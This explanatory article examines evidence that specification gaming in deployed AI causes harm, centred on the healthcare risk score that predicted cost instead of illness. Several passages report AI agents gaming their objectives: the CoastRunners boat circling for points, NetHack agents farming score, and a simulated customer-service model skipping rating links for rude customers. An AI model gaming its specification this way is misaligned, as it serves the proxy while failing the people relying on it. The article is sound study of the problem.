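# Specification gaming in deployed AI systems: the evidence for harm from bias and misinformation

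## What specification gaming is and how harm can be shown

Engineers build most modern AI systems by optimisation. They choose a quantity that a computer can calculate, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the system until that quantity is about as high (or as low) as it will go. The quantity is rarely what people care about. For example, an employer wants good staff but has records of whom it hired before, and a website's owner wants satisfied readers but can count clicks. The quantity usually tracks the goal closely enough for the system to be useful, but sometimes a system scores well on the quantity while serving the goal badly.

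Researchers usually define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The definition comes from *Specification gaming*, a 2020 article by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues from the AI laboratory DeepMind. Their everyday example is a student who gets the right answers by copying someone else's homework, without learning the material.

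That definition combines several ideas that are useful to name separately. The target is what the designers, or the people a system affects, want. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the target. The objective is the quantity the system maximises or predicts. In predictive systems, the proxy is usually introduced through the label, which is the outcome recorded for each past case and the thing the model learns to predict. If the label is "this person got the job", the model learns to predict who got jobs, even if the employer hoped it would learn something else.

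Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, draw similar distinctions using the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is everything the designer wants, which is for the robot to deliver the mug intact and in reasonable time without breaking anything else. The design specification is what the designer actually writes down, such as a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is what the robot does once deployed. Designers often learn that the formula was wrong by watching the robot follow it.

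*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of surprising machine behaviour, describes two obstacles to training a system on the target itself. Some targets, such as a suitably polite tone, are too hard to state precisely. Others are achieved too rarely for a system to learn from them. In the dungeon game NetHack, a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carrying it back to the surface. This happens so seldom that researchers commonly train agents on the game's running score instead. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters.

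### The CoastRunners boat

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) is the original account of the best-known example of specification gaming. Researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, by reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries out actions and gradually does more of whatever brings reward. Most people take the point of the game to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting green blocks along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers used that score as the reward, assuming that a boat with a high score would finish the race.

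The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three blocks, timing each pass for when they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. On average, it scored 20 percent higher than human players.

Here the target was finishing the race and the proxy was the score. The researchers had made the score the reward, so it was also the objective, and the agent did very well on it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore attribute the fault to the specified task, not the learning algorithm. They also warn that the problem can grow as algorithms improve. A weak learner might never find the lagoon, and would end up closer to what the designer wanted.

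Dharna and colleagues also conclude that reading the scoring rule is not enough to judge it. Rewarding a player for picking up items along a path looks like a sensible way to keep the player on the path. It failed in this game because the items reappeared and a lagoon gave the player room to circle and collect them again. Whether a proxy is good therefore depends on the setting. A measure that works well in one hospital or country can fail in another, even if the formula stays the same.

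### From games to deployed systems

OpenAI called the boat's behaviour harmless and amusing, and most of the clear cases are of that kind. Krakovna keeps a public list of them, which had around 60 entries in 2020 and more than 70 by the time of AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*. Typical entries include flipped Lego bricks and robots that slide along the floor on hooked legs. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) notes that researchers have more recently also documented such behaviour in language-model agents, which act through software tools.

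This is partly because researchers often test learning algorithms in games, which are easy to simulate and often run faster than real time. Games also make the mismatch easy to see. Anyone who watches the clip knows that the boat is supposed to finish the race and can see that it didn't. There is no comparable clip for a system that ranks job applicants. Rudner and Toner point out that crude failures usually become obvious before deployment, and that the more worrying ones are subtle and slow, and may become visible only after long use or at large scale. If they are right, the failures that reach the public will tend to be the hardest to demonstrate.

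*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, examines whether future AI systems might seek power against human wishes, with disastrous results. Specification gaming is one way a system could come to pursue the wrong goal, so it matters to Hadshar's argument whether it happens outside the laboratory. She concedes that most clear examples come from toy environments, but writes that some deployed systems have already gamed their specifications and that harm has followed, "particularly in the areas of bias and misinformation".

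Her example of bias is a healthcare screening system that predicted costs, and so rated Black patients as less sick than they were, because less money is spent on their care. Her example of misinformation is the falsehoods of large language models, programs trained to predict the next piece of a text. Rudner and Toner had already described next-word prediction as a powerful but far from perfect proxy for giving a sensible response.

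Hadshar qualifies the second example. Krakovna, one of her interviewees, told her that it is a matter of judgement whether such falsehoods are specification gaming or a capability failure, meaning that the model is not good enough at its task. Krakovna is first author of the standard definition and keeps the list, so her doubt deserves some weight. Hadshar also reports that no known example of specification gaming had been catastrophic. She reasons that a wrong objective would cause large-scale harm only if it were subtle enough that people still deployed the system where the stakes were high, and then diverged extremely from what they intended.

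Her review draws on the literature, a database of examples and interviews with six researchers, all of whom work on existential risk. She acknowledges that she interviewed no sceptics, which is a real limitation for her larger question. The more pressing limitation for her claim about present harm is that she supports it with only two examples and partly withdraws the second. Whether the claim holds depends on the studies of the individual systems.

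### The four links

A claim that specification gaming has harmed people is really a chain of four claims:

1. A proxy diverges from the target.
2. A system optimises that proxy.
3. People get different treatment or different information as a result.
4. Those people end up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

It is easy to establish the first two and assume the rest. Amazon's résumé-screening tool, as Rudner and Toner describe it, is a well-known case in which only the first two are established. To build a tool that picked out strong candidates, Amazon's engineers trained it on the résumés of people the company had already hired. It rated applicants from one to five stars and learned to mark down résumés that contained words such as "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The tool therefore followed a bad proxy, but Rudner and Toner add that it is unclear how much anybody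 used it in practice, so the case does not show that any applicant lost a job because of it.

The fourth link can fail even when the third holds. Suppose a flawed score keeps some people out of a support programme. Many would call losing a place unfair whatever happens next. Whether their health or income suffered depends on whether the programme does any good, and a study of the score cannot show that. The finding of harm also depends on what the model is compared with. A biased model may treat people worse than a better model would, but no worse than the clerk or rule of thumb it replaced. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they answer different questions, and writers on these cases do not always say which one they are making.

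Evidence of a bad outcome does not by itself establish the earlier links either. Rudner and Toner observe that a system with a well-specified objective can do harm because its designer is malicious or indifferent, or because something unrelated to the specification breaks. Krakovna's doubt about language models concerns the second link. A model may invent a date because it predicts text badly, in which case it has fallen short of its objective and better prediction should help. But if it invents the date because confident answers score well, it has met its objective, and more of the same training may make the problem worse. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) includes this condition in its working definition, under which an action counts as gaming only if the developers or users did not intend it and it also scores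 highly.

Establishing even the first link requires someone to say what the target was. For social media feeds, Rudner and Toner write that the ideal would "presumably" be to keep users engaged without radicalising some of them. A company might well reply that it wanted engagement and got it, while its users might want something else. The proxy then matches the company's target but not the users', and people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether anything went wrong.

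### Which evidence bears on which link

The strongest evidence on the first two links comes from audits with internal data. The researchers have the system's scores, know what engineers trained it to predict, and can compare both with a better measure of the target for the same people. They can then measure how far the proxy departs from the target, and for whom. If the records also include staff decisions, the audit can provide evidence on the third link. It seldom does so for the fourth, because the records don't show what would have happened to people without the system.

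Outside auditors have less information. They can submit test cases, open dummy accounts or ask volunteers to share what a service shows them. These methods show how the system treats different people, which is evidence on the third link. The auditors can't see the objective, so they have to infer it from a pattern that several different objectives might produce.

The best way to show that a system changed people's lives is a field experiment, in which researchers randomly assign real users to different versions of the system. Random assignment makes the groups alike in other respects, so the system most likely caused any later difference between them. This provides evidence for the third link and, where the researchers measure something that matters to people, the fourth. Such experiments often run for only weeks or months, so they can miss effects that build up over years. They can also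 miss effects that spread from person to person, because users in the comparison group live in the same society as everyone else.

Laboratory studies are best at showing the mechanism. *SpecBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, measures the gap at the first link by using one set of software tests as the proxy and holding back a second set as the true objective. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight tasks in which a language model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, a customer service model is told to send every customer a link for rating the conversation, and the researchers measured how much more often it left out the link for a rude customer than for a friendly one. Every leading model they tested gamed its specification at least some of the time in most of the eight tasks. In four pairs of openly available models, the version with extra reinforcement learning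 for reasoning did so 32 to 170 percent more often than its predecessor. This is good evidence that such training strengthens the behaviour, but the customers were simulated, so nobody received worse service.

It is an open question how far such results carry over to real use. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and found none with high external validity, meaning findings they could confidently extend to deployment. They rated the evidence for reward hacking, a near-synonym of specification gaming, as "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality of the evidence rather than the likelihood of the behaviour. Their concern was loss of human control, but laboratory findings about bias or falsehood are just as hard to extend to deployment.

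Incident reports, by contrast, describe real-world events, and a good one can document that a particular system did a particular thing to a particular person. They don't show how often failures happen, because nobody counts the times when nothing went wrong, and they rarely establish why the system behaved as it did. Hadshar cites three such reports to support the claim that language models often produce false content. One is a news article about a Meta model that stayed online for three days, and the other two are database entries on Microsoft's Bing chatbot, one about a mistaken date and one about threats to users. An entry in an incident database also doesn't mean that anyone was harmed. For example, the AI Incident Database lists OpenAI's article on the CoastRunners boat as a risk that arises after deployment.

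## How accurate prediction of the wrong quantity produces bias

Hadshar's example of bias was a healthcare system that predicted patients' costs instead of how ill they were. If equally sick patients receive different amounts of care, their costs differ, so a model that predicts cost accurately will score them differently. Making its predictions more accurate does not remove this bias. Unlike the boat circling its lagoon, the model took no actions and found no loophole.

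### A worked example

Suppose a hospital wants to offer extra support to its sickest patients. Its target is need, which for simplicity is the number of chronic conditions a patient has. The hospital has no clean record of need, but it does have a record of every bill, so its engineers use next year's cost as the label. Suppose too that cost arises like this:

cost = k × access × need

Here k is the yearly price of treating one condition in full, and access is the share of that treatment the patient gets. Access can fall below 1 when a patient lives far from a clinic, can't take time off work or distrusts doctors. In this invented example, k is $5,000, and access is 1.0 in group A and 0.8 in group B.

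Now give the hospital a perfect model, one that predicts next year's cost to the dollar.

| Chronic conditions | Predicted cost, group A | Predicted cost, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $15,000 | $12,000 |
| 4 | $20,000 | $16,000 |
| 5 | $25,000 | $20,000 |
| 6 | $30,000 | $24,000 |

If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $20,000, a patient in group A qualifies with four conditions, but a patient in group B must have five. A patient with score s has a need of s ÷ (k × access), so at any given score, group B patients are 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as sick as group A patients.

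This is label-choice bias, in which groups are treated unequally because the label departs from the target by a different amount for each. If access were 0.8 for everyone, cost would understate everyone's need by a fifth but still rank patients correctly, and the hospital could lower its threshold to compensate. The inequality starts in the care people received before anyone built a model. The programme adds to that shortfall because it uses the score to decide who gets extra care.

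### Why accuracy tests miss the fault

A common test of a risk score is calibration, which requires people with the same score to have the same average outcome, regardless of group. For example, if a loan default score is calibrated, Black and white applicants with an estimated 10 percent chance of default will default at similar rates (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*). The test has moral appeal because decisions based on a calibrated score treat similarly risky people similarly (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023, *Designing equitable algorithms*).

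Whether a model is calibrated depends on which outcome one checks, and at the invented hospital one could check cost or need. Patients with a score of $20,000 cost $20,000 on average in both groups, so the model is calibrated for cost. But these patients have four conditions in group A and five in group B, so it is miscalibrated for need. An engineer who compares the predictions with the following year's bills will find no error in either group at any score, so comparing error rates won't help either. No test that uses only scores and costs can reveal the fault, because the groups differ in need at the same cost and the test doesn't measure need.

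Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited the real healthcare system in 2019 and found that it too was calibrated for cost but not for health. They concluded that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health" (quoted in Autor's 2025 lecture slides, *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*). This holds as long as spending differs between equally sick groups. In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021), Mullainathan and Obermeyer, two of the same researchers, describe this mechanism as distinct from other sources of algorithmic bias and harder to detect.

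Detecting this bias requires a second measure of need. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical decision-support systems before deployment, sets three conditions for such a measure. It must not be a function of the training label or of the features used to construct that label. A clinician must be able to defend it as tracking need rather than use of services. It must also come from outside the data fed to the model. *RISED* lists using the training label as a common mistake. If no available measure meets all three conditions, it treats the audit result as informational rather than as a pass or fail.

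The invented example shows why the conditions are so strict. Suppose the hospital measures need by counting the diagnoses on file, and doctors have diagnosed only 80 percent of the health conditions in group B because they see those patients less often. A group B patient with five conditions then has four on file, the same number as the group A patient with the same score, so the audit would find no bias in the model. This worry is realistic, since *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) includes underdiagnosis from substandard care among the ways labels become biased. An audit that relies on medical records may understate the problem.

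Calibration is a weak guarantee of fairness even when the label is sound. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to deny loans to minority applicants and scores everyone by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If applicants of every race default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still turn away creditworthy people who live in risky areas. Using more information about each applicant would fix this problem, but it can make things worse when the label is faulty.

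### Removing race from the inputs

Withholding race from the model to prevent racial bias, which researchers call blinding or "fairness through unawareness", changes nothing in the invented hospital. A group B patient with five stable conditions cost $20,000 last year, so a model that has last year's bills predicts $20,000 again, even without information about group, because past spending already reflects access. Even without past bills, other inputs can carry the same information. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the example of where a person lives, and concludes that blinding is generally insufficient for this reason.

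Dropping the sensitive attribute also fails to reduce disparities reliably on real data. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) tested this approach in four policy settings. Disparities shrank somewhat but did not disappear in two of them, school crowdfunding and student outcomes. The approach made no difference in a housing safety task, and in a task concerning the mental health of jail inmates, removing race made the models slightly less fair on average.

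Leaving race out of a model can also do harm when the label is a good one. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained models to estimate diabetes risk from US health survey data on 18,000 people. They treated screening as worthwhile for patients whose risk is above 1.5 percent. For a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5, the model without race estimated a risk of about 1.15 percent, but the actual rate among Asian patients with that estimate was close to 2 percent. Using this model, nearly 14 percent of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9 percent of white patients would have one that wasn't worthwhile. Including race improved the predictions because it added information about diabetes risk that age and body mass index did not.

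When the label is cost, race also adds information about access to care. A model given race as an input can learn that group B patients cost less than equally ill patients in other groups, and score them lower for that reason. Whether an input helps therefore depends on whether it adds information about the target or about the gap between the target and the label.

### When more data makes decisions worse

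Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that adding an input to a model can make its predictions worse when the label is biased. Engineers commonly give a model all the data they have, expecting useful inputs to improve the predictions and useless ones to do no harm.

Suppose the invented hospital has equal numbers of group A and group B patients at every level of illness, and the model's only input is an accurate count of each patient's conditions. Patients with four conditions cost $20,000 in group A and $16,000 in group B, so the model's best prediction for them is $18,000. That is off by $2,000 for each patient, but the model still ranks patients perfectly by need. If it is also given group membership or last year's bills, its cost predictions become exact, and it ranks group B patients below equally sick patients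 from group A.

The theorem compares two models trained on the same label. The simpler one uses a set of inputs X, and the fuller one uses X plus some further inputs Z. Measured against the target, the average squared error of the fuller model exceeds that of the simpler one by

(gain in predicting the label) − 2 × (covariance of the fuller model's prediction with the target, given X)

The first term is the extra variation in the label that Z explains, and it can't be negative. This gain in predicting the label counts against the fuller model because it measures how far Z moves the predictions for people who are alike on X. Moving those predictions adds error unless they move with the target, and the covariance measures how much they do.

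If the covariance is zero or negative, extra inputs that change the predictions make them worse. For a single input whose effect is linear, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues reduce this to a simple rule, which is to leave the input out if, among people alike on the other inputs, its correlation with the label and its correlation with the target have opposite signs, or if the second is zero. Meeting this condition is sufficient for harm but not necessary. The formula implies that, in the linear case, an input whose two correlations have the same sign still does harm if its covariance with the target is less than half as large as its covariance with the label.

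The rule applies to the hospital because group has zero correlation with need once the number of conditions is fixed. Need can be expressed in the same units as the predictions by using the cost of full treatment, which is $20,000 for four conditions. The simpler model predicts $2,000 too little for both groups, so its mean squared error is 4 million. The fuller model is exactly right for group A but predicts $4,000 too little for group B, so its mean squared error is 8 million.

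Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use an example from policing to explain how the same factor can be linked to more arrests but less offending. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Police there catch a larger share of offences, so that person has probably committed fewer. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person is less likely than the other to offend in future, but more likely to be arrested. Adding the neighbourhood to a model that already uses past arrests therefore improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime.

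To apply the rule, an engineer needs to know how an input correlates with both the label and the target, but the target usually hasn't been recorded. When Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied their argument to 25,918 felony arrest cases from one US county, they had to simulate who reoffended, and whether leaving out the neighbourhood helped depended on the assumptions in the simulation. They also prove that more inputs do generally help if the label differs from the target only by independent random noise. Designers therefore need a theory of how the label came about, even if they only want a prediction.

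Healthcare allows a more direct test, because the data that Obermeyer and colleagues released contain both spending and measures of illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict the same label, future cost. One used 150 inputs covering demographics, current health and past spending, and the other used only the 128 of those that described current health. They counted patients as high-needs if they had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. At every programme size, the model with fewer inputs selected more high-needs patients and more Black patients.

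The released data are synthetic, generated to resemble confidential patient records. The smaller model omitted past spending and every demographic variable at once, so the comparison can't show the effect of removing race alone. The comparison is still good evidence that a biased label can make informative inputs harmful, and that accuracy and equity don't have to conflict.

### Goodhart's law

The hospital's model only makes predictions. Its forecasts don't change what patients need or cost, except through feedback loops, in which decisions based on a score change the data for the next model. Other systems choose actions, which can make the proxy diverge from the target.

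This problem is usually called Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people start using it for control. People now apply the law to so many different failures that *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of it.

In the regressional form, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise. Picking the highest scorers therefore means picking partly for noise, so they tend to be worse than their scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this form as unavoidable with any inexact measure. Its effect depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the effect is very weak when the errors follow a normal distribution.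 If very large errors are common enough (formally, if the errors have a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's), a higher score goes with a worse result among the highest scorers, which is a particular danger for any programme that admits only the top few percent.

The extremal form occurs when a relation that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for. The CoastRunners boat is another example. In ordinary play, points rose with progress around the course, but this relation broke down at the scores the agent reached.

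Both of these forms require only that somebody select cases by their score, whereas the causal form requires an intervention that changes the proxy without a matching change in the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against a reward model, which learns to score the quality of answers, illustrates the causal form with answer length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so the reward model may learn to reward length. Training a language model to maximize that score then produces longer answers that are no better.

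The adversarial form involves another party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, which may not be true, that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and some people responded by breeding cobras.

Label-choice bias is one of the forms that need only selection. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a case in which the decision-maker ignores a second cause of the metric. In the hospital, that cause is access to care. (Their model adds the two causes, while the cost formula multiplies them, but taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.) Their model has no groups, so the ignored cause acts mostly as extra noise. In the hospital, access differs systematically between groups, so the errors keep falling on the same people. But nothing there widens the gap between cost and need over time.

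When a system acts, even a small fault in the proxy can ruin the result. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example with three states: an ordinary one, a valuable end goal, and a stepping stone that is slightly unpleasant in itself. The designer's formula mistakenly gives the stepping stone a small reward, say a twentieth of the goal's reward. An agent that reaches the goal must then spend a very long time in the ordinary state, so it earns more of the mistaken reward, on average, by staying on the stepping stone indefinitely and giving up the goal. A passive model that only predicted this slightly wrong reward would have made slightly wrong predictions.

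### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when optimising an incomplete objective leaves people worse off than they were at the start. In the paper's model, people value several attributes of the world, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. The designer gives a robot, which stands for any AI system, an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and the robot maximises it.

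Their first theorem is that if the process settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could still trade a little of it for something that counts toward its objective. The lowest possible value might be tolerable, but their second theorem gives conditions under which human welfare eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the designer mentioned and however the robot goes about its task.

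The result depends heavily on its conditions. Welfare and resource use must both rise continuously with every attribute. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns can help to ensure. At least one attribute missing from the robot's objective must be able to fall very far. The robot must also optimise completely, with nobody revising its objective during the process.

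Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total welfare is the sum of the four. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. Welfare is highest with 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, the optimum is about 7.1 of each of those and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In a simulation that starts from a feed with high diversity and well-being, welfare rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly.

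The theorem gives a reason to expect harm from prolonged optimisation of an incomplete objective, but because of that early rise, it can't show whether a particular feed has passed the turning point. A cost predictor doesn't fit the model, because it does nothing to raise costs. A feed that a company keeps tuning for engagement fits better, although companies do revise their objectives. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also write that engagement metrics contribute to misinformation and polarisation, but they take that claim from other work, and their proof doesn't support it.

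They offer two remedies within the model. If the robot can hold constant every attribute its objective leaves out, any gain on the objective is a real gain. Alternatively, people can revise the objective at regular intervals so that it always covers what they currently care about most. This guarantees improvement for as long as some attributes matter more than others, provided the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the pace of revision. But the model assumes that people can observe every attribute each time they revise. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers of a real feed would have to revise its objective without one of the measurements they most need.

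## The healthcare algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Hospitals have more of the measurements they need than feed designers do. They keep diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings as well as bills, so a researcher with access can check a cost prediction against patients' health. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues did this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, which the journal *Science* published in October 2019. They used patient data from 2013 to 2015 to audit a commercial risk score that health systems across the United States were using to choose patients for extra care.

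Unlike most outside auditors, this team had the algorithm's inputs, scores and label, and records of the patients' later health and costs. None of the team took money from the manufacturer, and they did not contact it until the analysis was complete.

### The programme and its score

Health systems use the score to help choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which aim to prevent serious complications in people with complex illnesses. Enrolled patients get specially trained nurses and extra primary-care visits for closer monitoring, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. The extra staff are expensive, so a health system can enrol only a few patients and wants those who would benefit most.

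Finding those patients is hard because it means estimating how each person would fare with and without the programme. Health systems avoid the problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so they only have to predict need. The developers of this algorithm predicted cost instead. The audit tests the use of cost as a proxy for need, but accepts the assumption that the neediest patients benefit most without testing it.

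The algorithm uses a year of insurance claims data, including the patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnosis and procedure codes, medications and detailed costs, but not race. It is trained to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for enrolment if their score was at or above the 97th percentile. It referred patients from the 55th percentile up to the 97th to their primary-care doctor, who saw information from their records and considered whether the programme would help them. It did neither for patients with lower scores.

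Health systems use this software and competing products to score roughly 200 million Americans a year, according to industry estimates. SCAN Health Plan's *dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides on the study, gives a figure of 70 million patients a year for this software alone.

Cost was the standard label in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies had built similar tools. One reason to predict cost was that the programmes exist partly to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs might offer the largest savings.

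Obermeyer and colleagues accept that this is reasonable, but point out that care management does not lower every kind of spending. It works mainly by preventing sudden crises that put people in hospital, and it raises spending on primary care and help at home. So even a health system that cared only about money might do better to predict avoidable costs.

### What the researchers compared

The sample consisted of primary-care patients at one large academic hospital, all covered by risk-based contracts, which make the hospital bear some of the financial risk of its patients' care. It included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white and reported no other race or ethnicity. Many patients appear in more than one year, so the data contain 11,929 patient-years for Black patients and 88,080 for white patients. About 71 percent of patients had commercial insurance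 and the rest had Medicare, the public programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. The average age was 51.

There are many definitions of algorithmic fairness, and they can't all hold at once. The team chose calibration because the programme treats patients with the same score alike. If R is the score and H is a patient's health in the year the score is meant to predict, the absence of bias means that

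E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white]

where E is the average. The researchers ran the same test with cost in place of H.

The researchers measured health by the number of active chronic conditions, taken from the diagnoses in patients' electronic records, and by laboratory results and vital signs that indicate how severe the most common illnesses are. The programme might have improved the health of high scorers during the year, which would distort a comparison of scores with health. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect of this kind.

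Black patients had an average of 1.90 active conditions, 58 percent more than the average of 1.20 for white patients. But the average Black patient's score was only slightly higher, at the 52nd percentile compared with the 50th for the average white patient.

### Equal scores, unequal health

Patients whose scores reached the 97th percentile were automatically identified for enrolment. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3 percent more than the 3.8 among white patients. Black patients were also sicker than white patients at other levels of the score.

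At equal scores, Black patients also had worse laboratory results and vital signs than white patients, with higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function, higher cholesterol and more severe anaemia. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher.

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that these two gaps imply differences in mortality of 7.6 percent for blood pressure and 30 percent for diabetes. They extrapolated these percentages from clinical trials and long-term studies of other people, and did not count deaths among the patients themselves. The percentages therefore indicate how serious such gaps can be, but don't measure how many people the algorithm killed.

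Costs, by contrast, were nearly equal at equal scores. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients cost $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. These differences of 3 to 4 percent mean that, if anything, the algorithm slightly underestimated Black patients' costs relative to white patients'. An engineer who checked its predictions against the bills would have found little to correct, as at the invented hospital in the previous section.

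A gap in spending explains how these results fit together. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients. Black patients in the sample still cost more on average, at $8,442 a year compared with $7,540 for white patients, because they were sicker. But their higher costs did not fully reflect how much sicker they were.

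Part of the $1,801 gap arises because patients had different illnesses, and some illnesses cost more to treat than others. When the researchers held constant the specific illnesses instead of their number, the gap fell to $1,144. The mix of illnesses therefore explains a little over a third of the gap, and the rest remains between patients with the same illnesses.

The gap is also an average, and it may describe the sickest patients poorly. Middlebury's *Replication Study* (2024), a university course exercise, uses synthetic data the researchers released. In these data, the difference in cost is fairly stable among patients with up to five conditions, who are the vast majority, but varies widely among patients with more than five, probably because there are so few of them.

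### Why equally sick patients cost different amounts

Black patients also received a different mix of care, with lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. They seem to have received less care early and more once they were seriously ill, although the cost categories alone can't prove that.

Obermeyer and colleagues draw on earlier research for two kinds of explanation. The first is poverty. Insurance pays for a doctor's visit, but a patient still has to get there, take time off work, arrange childcare and know that the symptom is worth a visit. These barriers affect Black patients more to the extent that race and poverty are correlated.

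The second is race itself, through discrimination or through the relationship between patients and doctors. The strongest evidence the researchers cite is a trial in Oakland by Alsan, Garrick and Graziani, who randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white primary-care provider. Significantly more patients took up recommended preventive care when the provider was Black. Other research, some of which points to the Tuskegee study as a cause, finds that Black patients trust the healthcare system less. In that study, government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Psychologists have also found that doctors perceive Black patients differently, for example when judging how much pain a patient can tolerate.

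The audit's data can't show how much each of these factors contributed, because they include bills and health records but not the reasons a patient skipped an appointment or a doctor didn't refer someone. The score is biased whichever factors mattered most. But a better label would not make specialists easier to reach, and how to address the underlying gap in care depends on what caused it.

### The swap simulation

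The study's most quoted result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The researchers got the 46.5 percent figure from a simulation that rearranges patients under the existing scores, without training a new model.

The researchers set a threshold, such as the 97th percentile, and compared the number of chronic conditions in a white patient just above it and a Black patient just below it. If the Black patient was sicker, they swapped the two. They repeated this until the next white patient above the threshold was as sick as the next Black patient below it. This raised the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile to 46.5 percent, and raised it at every other threshold above the 50th percentile.

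The simulation measures the disparity, but it is a poor forecast of which patients a better algorithm would select. It relies on data on illness during the year that the score was meant to predict, which no algorithm would have in advance. It also moves places only from white patients to Black patients.

An invented example with four places shows why that matters. Suppose the programme uses the score to admit three white patients, who have two, three and five conditions, and one Black patient, who has five. It leaves out a white patient with six conditions and three Black patients with five, four and three. Two swaps replace the white patients who have two and three conditions with the Black patients who have five and four. The swapping then stops, because the remaining admitted white patient is sicker than the remaining Black candidate. Black patients now hold three of the four places, but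 the sickest patient, who is white and has six conditions, is still left out. If the programme had taken the four sickest patients, two would have been Black.

The study tested new labels, but those tests did not produce the 46.5 percent figure, which later writers often treat as the effect of a new label. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the rise to "re-labelling the target from cost to a measure of illness", and *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* attributes it to replacing the proxy.

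Obermeyer and colleagues also confuse matters in their abstract by describing the figure as the percentage of Black patients "receiving additional help". The simulation concerns patients whom the score automatically identified for the programme, and many fewer patients enrolled than were identified.

The exact size of the result also deserves some caution, because it seems to depend on details of the analysis. In *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, Mullainathan reports that the same kind of swap produced a rise from 17.7 to only 36.1 percent, and that Black patients at the threshold had 28 percent more illness, instead of 26.3 percent. Both versions show a large disparity.

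### Retraining on a different label

To test the effect of a different label, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. The first predicted total cost, as the commercial algorithm does. The second predicted avoidable cost, the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would be active in the coming year.

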